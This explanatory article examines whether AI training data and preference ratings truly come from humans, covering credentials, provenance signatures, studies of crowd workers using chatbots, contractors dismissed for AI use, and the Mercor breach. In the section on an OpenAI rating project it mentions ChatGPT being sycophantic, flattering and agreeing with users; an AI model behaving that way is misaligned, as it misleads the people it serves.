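# Attesting that training data and feedback come from humans

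## What it means to attest that data is human

Companies train AI language models partly on web text, small paid tasks, and judgments of model answers that they believe came from people. Language models can now produce all of this material. An *attestation* of human origin is a statement by an identifiable party, usually cryptographically signed, that something about the person or file behind a piece of data is true. For example, a platform might attest that an account belongs to a real person, or a camera maker might attest that a photograph came from one of its cameras. Whether such a statement is enough for a developer depends on how the data enter training and what "human" was supposed to guarantee.

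### Where human data enters a model

A model first learns from a *pretraining corpus*, a large body of text or media. The web is the largest source of that text, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer's choice of sites affects how much of this text it collects.

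*Crowdwork*, small paid tasks that many people do online, is used later and in more places. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 58% had done so to evaluate model outputs and 38% to train models, so the same workforce supplies both training data and evaluations.

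*Preference data* records which of two or more answers a rater preferred. In the usual procedure, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt and collects their choices. The developer then uses these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, and adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. The method relies on people finding it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Collecting the data is still expensive. Lambert's example of a small contract with a data vendor runs six weeks and costs about half a million dollars.

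The standard formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

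If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A, the gap between the two scores should be about 1, since $\sigma(1)$ is roughly 0.73. Now suppose that 20 of those raters, otherwise no different from the rest, ask a chatbot that always favours B instead of deciding for themselves. A's share drops to about 58% and the gap shrinks to about a third. With 32 such raters, B comes out just ahead and training pushes the model toward the answer that most people liked less, though none of the 100 records would look odd on its own.

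Real chatbots are rarely as lopsided as the one in the example, but the example gets the direction right. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Random clicking shrinks the gap toward zero but never reverses it, whereas a bias that many raters share because they consulted the same chatbot can reverse it.

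### Two reasons to want people

One reason for wanting human data is that the developer is trying to measure human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth as labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters make these judgements under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree, so there is no correct answer to check a judgement against. If a chatbot supplied the judgement, the developer has learned what a chatbot prefers rather than what people prefer, however sensible the judgement was. But Velutharambath and colleagues point out that AI help may matter much less for tasks that are factual or involve looking things up.

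Developers need to know whether feedback comes from people, even though they openly use AI feedback in bulk themselves. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, and cites academic results in which it performs about as well as human feedback. This seems a good argument against requiring human feedback everywhere, but by Lambert's account the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A developer that wants a model's verdicts can generate them far more cheaply than it can hire raters, so paying the human price for unlabelled machine output benefits only the seller.

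The other reason is that repeated training on earlier models' output can reduce later models' quality and variety, a failure known as *model collapse*. Lambert says, however, that mixing in human data and filtering largely avoid it.

What must be attested depends on the reason for wanting human data. A careful AI-written encyclopaedia entry might do no harm in a pretraining corpus, but it would be worthless as evidence of what its supposed author thinks. If one person writes ten sincere reviews under ten names, a corpus gains ten human texts, but an opinion poll wrongly counts that person's opinion ten times.

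### Five claims inside one word

A rater might join a crowdwork platform, show her passport, and receive the one account she is allowed. Later she logs in, passes a face check, and sees two answers to a question about a rental deposit. She has to pick the better one and explain why in a sentence. She copies both answers into a chatbot, then pastes its choice and explanation into the form. The platform signs the record and sends it to the developer.

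Is that record human? The word covers at least five separate claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the rater's case |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A living person is operating the account or device at the moment of the check | Holds |
| Uniqueness | This person has only one account or credential in the system | Holds |
| Continuity | The person working now is the one who enrolled | Holds |
| Authorship | This person, and not a model, wrote or judged this particular item | Fails |
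| Integrity | Nobody has changed the item or its recorded history since signing | Holds |

Four of the five properties hold, but the developer still has a chatbot's opinion recorded under a person's name. Integrity works slightly against the developer, because the signature preserves the chatbot's verdict unchanged.

Each claim can also fail while the others hold. Uniqueness needs its own check because one person can have several digital identities, as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its digital identity guidelines. Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party controls many accounts that a system counts as separate people. In the earlier example, it took 32 of the 100 raters to put B ahead. One person with 47 extra accounts could do the same without persuading anybody. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a result by the computer scientist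 John Douceur that such attacks are always possible without a logically central authority to certify identities. The drawback of ensuring uniqueness is therefore that somebody has to keep a list of identities.

An ordinary login is meant to establish continuity. NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management* describes authentication as establishing that a claimant is a subscriber whom the system has authenticated before. If a rater lends her account to a cousin, continuity fails, even though the cousin is human and may rate carefully.

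Authorship is harder to define because it comes in degrees. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human drafts polished by AI, human drafts translated by AI, and AI drafts polished by a person. Authorship can also differ between two fields of the same form. The rater could have chosen answer A herself and asked the chatbot only to tidy her sentence. Her choice would then be good preference data, but her sentence would be a doubtful sample of human prose.

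### Vouching for people, vouching for files

Attestation schemes vouch either for people or for files. Both kinds depend on the *digital signature*. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the data to produce a signature, which anyone can check using the public key. If a single character of the data changes, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. According to NIST's glossary, a digital signature provides evidence of the data's origin, evidence that the data are intact, and a signer who cannot later disown them. It does not provide evidence that the data are true.

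In methods that vouch for people, an issuer checks that an applicant is real and has not enrolled before, then issues a credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes credentials of this kind. An ordinary signed credential would leave the same trace at every site, so the holder would lose her anonymity. To prevent this, she can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which NIST describes as a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

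*The power and potential of zero knowledge proofs*, in Communications of the ACM, uses the *Where's Waldo* picture books to explain how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. In the usual telling, a player who has found Waldo covers the page with a much larger sheet of card, with a small hole cut in it so that only Waldo shows. The onlooker can see that the player found him but learns nothing about where he is on the page. With a personhood credential, the user proves the statement "I hold a valid credential that I have not yet used on this site" without revealing which credential it is.

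This privacy makes it hard to notice when a credential has changed hands, because nobody can connect one use with the next. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to recheck the holder privately, and suggest that some issuers may find it easier to let credentials expire quickly.

Porcelli's design also deliberately does not attest that a person is present. A person shows state-issued identity data to one issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The person's browser spends one token at each participating site. The site learns that somebody with an identity document vouches for the visiting software, but not who. It also doesn't learn whether that person is the one reading, because the design lets people send a program in their place. Porcelli writes that the scheme "says nothing about content", and a machine may have written a page that a person vouches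 for. Adler and colleagues similarly acknowledge in a footnote that a verified user could hand an account to an AI or post AI-generated text from it. Their credential limits how many accounts that user can do this with, which is a real defence against the 47 extra accounts but does nothing to stop the rater with her one account.

The other family attaches the statement to the file. Its main example is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for signed records of how a file was made and edited. Any change to the file invalidates the record. A verifier checks that the record is well formed, has not been tampered with, and comes from a trusted signer. C2PA (2025) states that the standard does not assess whether the recorded history is true. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of misinformation regulation, concludes that such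 tools verify a file's source and integrity but do not establish whether a human made it without AI.

So neither family establishes authorship. Of the systems covered here, Humanly, a writing platform built by Zhu and colleagues, comes closest. It logs typing, pasting and use of its built-in AI assistant, then issues a signed certificate of the session. The rater's paste would appear in such a log. But when text is typed by hand, the log shows how the words entered the document, not where they came from. In a small user study with 30 people in each role, those who checked certificates rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5. Writers rated their side of the system at 3.73, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording.

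### Guessing from the text or the behaviour

The main alternative to attestation is to infer an item's origin, without anyone vouching for it, from the item itself or from how the person behaved while producing it. Researchers who hire crowd workers already do this, mostly by eye. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed such researchers, and of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 named an AI-like style as a sign, 28 named suspiciously fast completion, and only five had used an automated detector. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human from AI-assisted answers in this setting. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that detectors can misclassify the writing of non-native English speakers as AI-generated, which on a rating platform could mean refusing to pay honest workers.

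A developer using AI-text detectors can estimate the machine-made share of many documents much more reliably than it can judge whether a single document is machine-made. Visokay and colleagues estimate how often each detector mistakes human text for AI text and the reverse, using texts of known origin and web pages from before 2022, when AI text was scarce. They then correct the overall estimate for those errors. The correction matters because one detector caught only about 15% of the AI text in the non-English portion of a multilingual benchmark, and they did not use that detector on non-English pages. Their corrected estimate of the machine-made share of the web in August 2026 has a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

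Analysing text may not help at all with the rater, because although her sentence has a style, her choice between A and B is only a single bit. The other evidence is how she behaves while working. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which crowd workers labelled posts about well-being, told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser-based agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can fully rule out AI use. The copying flag would probably have caught the rater with her chatbot, but it would also have caught a conscientious colleague who copied an unfamiliar word into a dictionary.

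## Crowd workers who used language models to write summaries

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was the first study to measure how often crowd workers use chatbots to do their writing, based on both the text they submitted and their behaviour. It ran around 1 June 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork marketplace. The study reused a task from an older experiment, which needed human summaries because it examined how information gets lost as one person after another retells it. Each worker read the abstract of a medical paper and condensed it into about 100 words for one dollar. The task is tedious for a person but easy for a chatbot, so if workers were using chatbots for any task, they were probably using them for this one.

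Forty-four workers sent in 48 summaries, and 46 remained once the researchers had removed duplicates. That is a very small sample.

### A detector built for one task

GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector. They used the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the older experiment, which predates ChatGPT, as human examples, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions as machine examples. The detector correctly classified 99% of summaries held back from training, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. General-purpose detectors are rarely this accurate, but this one was built for a much narrower task.

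The detector gives each text a probability of being machine-made, so the count depends on the threshold chosen. Counting every summary above 50% gives 21 of the 46, or 46%. Counting only those above 98% gives 15, or 33%. The paper's headline range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds and is not a margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals are much wider, at 20% to 45% for the 98% threshold and 31% to 61% for the 50% threshold.

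A script on the page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, data the detector did not use. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. This proves little by itself, because many of them had pasted pieces of the abstract and rearranged them. The 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no wording with the abstract are stronger evidence. The detector, at its strict setting, flagged ten of them. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector rarely flags human writing, but five texts are too few to establish that. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of all human writing would still flag none of the five about one time in eight.

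### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimate of AI text on the web for their detectors' errors. For a single detector, such a correction takes only a short formula. Suppose $p$ is the true share of assisted texts. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the fraction of assisted texts that the detector catches, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the fraction of human texts that it flags by mistake. Then

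$$\text{share flagged} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For example, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% might flag 40% of a batch of 1,000 summaries (these numbers are made up). The estimated share of assisted summaries is then (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 41%. At that share, the detector would catch 371 of the 412 assisted summaries and wrongly flag 29 of the 588 human ones. The flagged share is close to the estimate because the 29 wrongly flagged summaries nearly offset the 41 missed ones.

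The detector's false positives and missed cases don't cancel out when few workers use language models. If the same detector flags 8% of a batch, the estimated share of texts written with a model's help falls to 3.5%, and 48 of the 80 texts flagged per 1,000 were written without that help.

Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked several OpenAI models to judge whether open-ended survey answers were AI-written. Four of their seven surveys dated from 2021, so they counted every flag on those as a mistake. On average, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 6% of those answers and GPT-4 flagged 42%. On the three surveys from 2023 and 2024, the two models flagged 31% and 54%. If each model caught every AI-written answer, the formula gives closer estimates of how many there were, 26% and 20%. A lower catch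 rate would raise both estimates.

The formula can also give an impossible result, a negative share of AI text. This happened on one of the later surveys, where GPT-4 flagged only 32% of answers, ten points below its average false positive rate. Answers in that survey were less than half as long as in the older ones, which may be why the old error rate didn't apply. The correction works only if someone has measured the detector's mistakes on very similar writing, as the researchers who studied the summaries did.

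### The follow-up on Prolific

Four to six weeks after the first study, the team and three new co-authors repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports three estimates of the share of the 161 summaries written with a language model. Counting the summaries the detector flagged gave 33.3% (95% interval 25.9% to 40.1%). Averaging the detector's calibrated probabilities gave 35.2% (29.8% to 40.6%). Correcting for both kinds of error, using the formula above, gave 35.4% (27.8% to 43.0%).

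The detector again flagged summaries that involved pasting more often than those that didn't (55% versus 9%). Some of that 9% may have been written by AI. If none of it was, and the detector flagged human-written summaries that involved pasting just as often, the corrected estimate could fall to about 27% of workers.

The team then tested whether it could reduce this figure. It split 720 workers into nine groups, each with a different combination of request and obstacle. Workers received no request, an indirect one ("in your own words") or an explicit one not to use language models. They also faced no obstacle, a block on copying and pasting, or an abstract shown as an image. The indirect request had almost no effect. Estimated use was 27.6% with neither measure and 15.9% with the explicit request and the image together, a drop of roughly two fifths.

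Asking workers afterwards did little to identify the rest. Thirty-one people had left near-certain signs of chatbot use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. The measures also had drawbacks. Workers who were explicitly asked not to use chatbots kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, and blocking paste removes one of researchers' best clues to chatbot use.

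Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried similar measures in the summer of 2025 with a short survey about drones. On Prolific, suspected use was 8% without an explicit request and zero with one, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference of four people could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may have used a model anyway, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

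### Good summaries that resemble each other

*Prevalence and Prevention* reports that summaries the detector flagged as written with a language model kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31.2% for the others. A developer who only wanted accurate summaries might prefer the flagged ones.

The flagged summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity against 27.1% for those classified as human. But a detector trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will tend to flag texts that share a style, so the flagged group was bound to look somewhat uniform.

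Other studies avoid this problem and find the same thing. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared text known to come from models with human answers from three surveys that predate ChatGPT. The model text was more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups. Xu and Malkin identified suspected users by their pasting and their own admissions rather than their style, and those users' answers were also more similar in meaning. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, and six of those 16 named Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. Relatives and friends were the most common choice.

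A developer who asks forty people for their opinions gets far fewer than forty independent ones if they all consulted the same chatbot, because their answers are similar.

### How the picture has moved since 2023

Neither summary study shows how common AI use is in crowdwork generally. Both used one task, which the researchers chose partly because chatbots do it easily, and both concern the models of 2023. The researchers also couldn't see the workers' screens, so they might not have been able to tell a worker who asked ChatGPT for a whole summary from one who asked it to tidy a finished draft, or they might have missed the tidied draft altogether. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six existing detectors on survey answers. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than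 a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. Depending on the survey, the best detector scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on answers that a model had written outright, but only between 0.64 and 0.74 on people's own answers that a model had polished.

Later researchers have counted in quite different ways. Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked people. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, logged keystrokes, looked for participants who had pasted text or typed far too little to have produced their answers, and checked each case by hand. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, came closest to seeing workers' screens. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by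 time. They then used a language model to judge from the overlapping chats whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 88 of 100 submissions.

| Source | Period of the data | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Summaries on Mechanical Turk | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention* | Summer 2023 | Summaries on Prolific | 33–35% |
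| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | By late 2024 | Prolific users who said they had used AI on open-ended questions | 34% |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific participants with AI-assisted or otherwise outsourced answers | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Participants flagged in one survey on Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Participants flagged in the same survey on Mechanical Turk | 83.7% |
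| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific submissions of every kind with ChatGPT's help | 1.0% |

Apart from Mechanical Turk, the figures fall steeply, probably mostly because each row counts something different. Sehgal and colleagues found no trend in their own data over more than three years. Of their 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it in only 7,100 of 712,930 submissions. A third of workers could therefore cheat on a dull writing task even if only 1% of all submissions were affected.

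The 1% figure covers every sort of study, including ones with nothing to write and tasks that workers abandoned. It leaves out chatbots other than ChatGPT, though three quarters of the workers regularly used at least one of them. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week presumably rely on it more than the average worker does. For Prolific surveys with open-ended questions, the 8% and 9% figures seem a better guide, and the rate could well be higher for tasks that consist entirely of writing.

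Self-reports look like the weakest evidence. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. A method that hides each person's answer gave an estimate of 14%, which was not clearly different. But about 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408 people whose histories the researchers read, more than 40% of the whole sample should have said yes. Some may have forgotten using AI once among hundreds of tasks.

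Counting pastes can also overstate language model use, since people copy and paste for many reasons. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That figure is at most an upper limit on how many used a language model there. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added checks against bots, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

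Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them lowers the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. This concentration may be the most useful finding for anyone buying data. A buyer who could identify such workers in advance would avoid most of the assisted submissions, but a small project that happened to hire several of them could get a very bad dataset.

At present little stops crowd workers from submitting AI-assisted work. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. In 60 of the decided cases, the study's instructions had plainly forbidden AI, and researchers approved and paid for all 60. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen AI-written answers, about one in seven said they had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment.

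### Real people, borrowed words

Prolific has advertised its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", as Rilla and colleagues note, and its workers' use of ChatGPT does not contradict that. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, insist on a distinction between people who get help from a model and programs that complete surveys on their own, which are a different problem with different remedies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the argument. The distinction is still sound, and the summary studies concern people who get help.

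Authorship was the only one of the five claims that failed in those studies. Real people took the job, and there is no sign that anyone borrowed an account or altered a summary after submitting it. The situation on Mechanical Turk in 2025 is less clear, because about 41% of Xu and Malkin's participants there had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or holding several accounts.

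Text detectors also cannot verify authorship when an answer contains no written text. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 53% of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, which is the form that preference data takes. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions. A credential proving that each account belonged to a different living person would not have excluded any of the 21 summaries flagged in 2023.

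## OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI to rate AI

Some people whom AI developers pay specifically for human judgement have also used chatbots to do the work. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for the news site 404 Media, that firms supplying OpenAI with contractors had dismissed several of them for this. Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to produce and check training data. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among Mercor's competitors.

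Two of the contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs over AI use. One contractor said it happened "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their own termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

These accounts show that the practice exists, but nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers knows how common it is. "Tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and three anonymous people can't see a whole project. Even a full list of dismissals would omit contractors whom reviewers didn't catch and include any whom they wrongly accused. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment. Mercor, a large supplier, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using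 language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

### What the contractors rate

A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers. One aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. It is unclear whether any of the dismissed contractors worked on this project, but a contractor who asked ChatGPT which answer was too flattering would get the opinion of the system that OpenAI is trying to correct.

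Using AI to rate conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. Usernames don't appear, and OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details, but the company acknowledges that the filter can miss some. If a contractor pastes a conversation into an outside chatbot, details of a stranger's medical or marital troubles may end up with another company. That would be a good reason to ban AI help even if the ratings were excellent.

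### Catching AI use without a detector

Some contractors review other contractors' work and check it for AI use. The written rules forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. Cox reports that they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and must not tell the suspected contractor what raised suspicion.

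Judging a pattern across many critiques is much more reliable than judging a single one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that some clue turns up in 60% of AI-written critiques and 10% of human ones. Finding it in one critique is a poor basis for dismissing anyone. But a reviewer who reads 20 critiques by the same person, and acts only when at least eight contain the clue, will catch 98% of people who had a chatbot write all 20 and wrongly accuse about one in 2,400 honest people.

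But the calculation assumes that the clue appears by chance, independently, in each honest critique. A contractor who likes dashes will use them in all 20, and reading another 20 won't show that the contractor is innocent. The rule is also nearly useless against occasional AI use. If a chatbot wrote two of a contractor's 20 critiques, the rule would catch that contractor about 0.3% of the time. It makes sense to keep the reasons secret so that people don't learn how to hide AI use, but this leaves a wrongly accused contractor with nothing specific to answer.

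### The rater who picked the worst answer

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one, sometimes to sabotage the training. They doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

The earlier example of 100 raters gives a rough idea of whether they were right. With honest ratings, 73 people choose answer A over answer B. If 20 typical raters start choosing at random, A's expected share falls to about 68%. If those 20 choose whichever answer they think is worse, it falls to about 64%. Earlier, it fell to 58% when 20 raters consulted a chatbot that always favoured B. Half of the raters would have to be saboteurs to produce a tie, compared with fewer than a third for chatbot users. Saboteurs shift the result less because those who prefer B vote for A.

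One saboteur among hundreds of raters does little damage when many people rate each item, but much more when only one or two do, as may happen with expensive expert work.

No proof of humanity would catch a rater who always picks the worst answer. A real person holds the account, does the work personally and submits a record that nobody alters, so all five claims hold. An ordinary quality check would be more likely to catch this rater, whose ratings will disagree with everyone else's. The same check could easily miss the contractor who used a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers may look sensible.

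### Interviews, background checks and monitoring

Data firms already check their workers quite extensively. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 workers and appears to be a Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge. One worker, under the pseudonym Katya, applied to Mercor by turning on her camera and talking to an AI interviewer named Melvin. To accept the job offer that followed, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

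Another Mercor worker, Chris, said the software, a program called Insightful, logged his hours to the second and monitored everything he did on the computer. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if he stopped typing for a few minutes, he had to respond to a prompt about whether he had been working. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, by which they mean the use of AI.

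| Measure | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video interview | Presence, during the interview | Who does the work afterwards |
| Background check | Uniqueness, if the firm compares applicants with existing workers | Who is using the account |
| Monitoring software | Presence, and authorship to some extent | Who is typing, and anything done while it is off |
| Review of finished work | Authorship, by inference | Ratings with no text to examine |

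Continuity is the weakest point. A firm could periodically compare the worker's face with the interview recording, but the workers described no such check. None of the measures protects integrity either, although there is no sign that anyone altered finished records in this case.

Monitoring may push people toward chatbots. Chris started reading instructions and finishing tasks off the clock, unpaid, because he was afraid of looking slow. The time allowed for each of a retail specialist's tasks fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help, so Mercor's record of her work left out the hours in which she consulted them.

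The client is even further from the worker than the data firm is. Workers often don't know which company they are working for, and those who find out may not tell anyone, even their colleagues. So in practice the client has to take the data firm's word that the data come from humans, and the data firm has to rely on the checks above.

### Accounts for rent

People also trade the accounts themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an arrangement in which the owner of an American or European account hires someone in another country, usually in the Global South, to do the work, and the two split the pay. Its reporters followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group named after Remotasks, a data-labelling company owned by Scale AI. They found no sign that the company was officially connected to the group.

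Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering such accounts, about 40 of which have since been removed for breaking the site's rules. Some of the accounts are fake, so buyers risk being cheated too. The data firms prohibit resale, and internal records show Scale AI fighting this kind of fraud and restricting users from some countries. The trade clearly exists, but the number of groups is weak evidence of how many accounts are sold.

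When someone rents an account, the owner's documents are genuine and the background check was accurate, but the person doing the work is not the person who was checked. The same is true when a rater lends her account to a cousin. The developer may lose nothing if the task is marking where speech starts and stops in a recording. It does lose something if it wanted to know how Europeans judge an answer about European customs, or if it was paying for a lawyer.

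### What leaked from Mercor

Checking workers' identities means storing a lot of information about them. In March 2026, attackers planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI services. Mercor used LiteLLM, and its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded workers' personal information. The public copy is a template, with a blank where each recipient's copy would list the kinds of data affected.

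In a separate update in June, Mercor (2026) wrote that the breach affected sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It did not say how many experts were affected.

Other accounts describe a much more serious breach, but they rest on allegations. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), court filings and the hackers' own claims refer to about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. They also suggest that the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers may be exposed. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, lists much the same material, but it adds little independent support because the complaint it summarises relies on public reporting.

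Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions, whose allegations extend to facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. The claim about videos has some support. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the hackers published samples including two videos that purportedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

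Mercor's "very limited subset" and the plaintiffs' figure of 40,000 people could both be accurate, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. But most of those five million are presumably not working for Mercor at any given time. According to 科技迷M, about 30,000 people work on Mercor's platform in a week, which is fewer than the 40,000 the plaintiffs cite.

Mercor may also have lost a client because of the breach. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended its work with the company, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement that all frontier labs had increased their work with it.

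Unlike a stolen password, a worker's face can't be changed, and a Social Security number is very hard to replace. Little of the allegedly stolen material would help to establish authorship. A passport scan or an interview video can't show whether a contractor consulted ChatGPT three months later, and of the items on the plaintiffs' list, only the screenshots might have.

### Is machine-made feedback worse?

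This effort protects the models only if AI feedback is worse than human feedback. The best-known direct comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), found little difference. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained small language models to summarise posts and hold helpful conversations, using people's preferences for one version and a larger model's preferences for another. Human judges then compared each version with a baseline trained with neither kind of feedback.

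For summaries, the judges preferred the version trained on human feedback to the baseline 73% of the time, and the version trained on AI feedback 71% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. When the judges compared the two summarisers directly, they split evenly. On a third task, avoiding harmful answers, they rated 88% of answers harmless from the version trained on AI feedback, against 76% from the version trained on human feedback.

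This is fairly strong evidence for ordinary tasks, and today's models are far better judges than those of 2023. But firms like Mercor increasingly hire people for different tasks. 科技迷M describes workers writing *rubrics*, detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain, sometimes only for problems that current models fail to solve, because that is what the client wants. Asking a current model for help with those rubrics is close to self-defeating. A rubric can also be used to grade many answers, so one bad rubric could do more harm than one bad vote.

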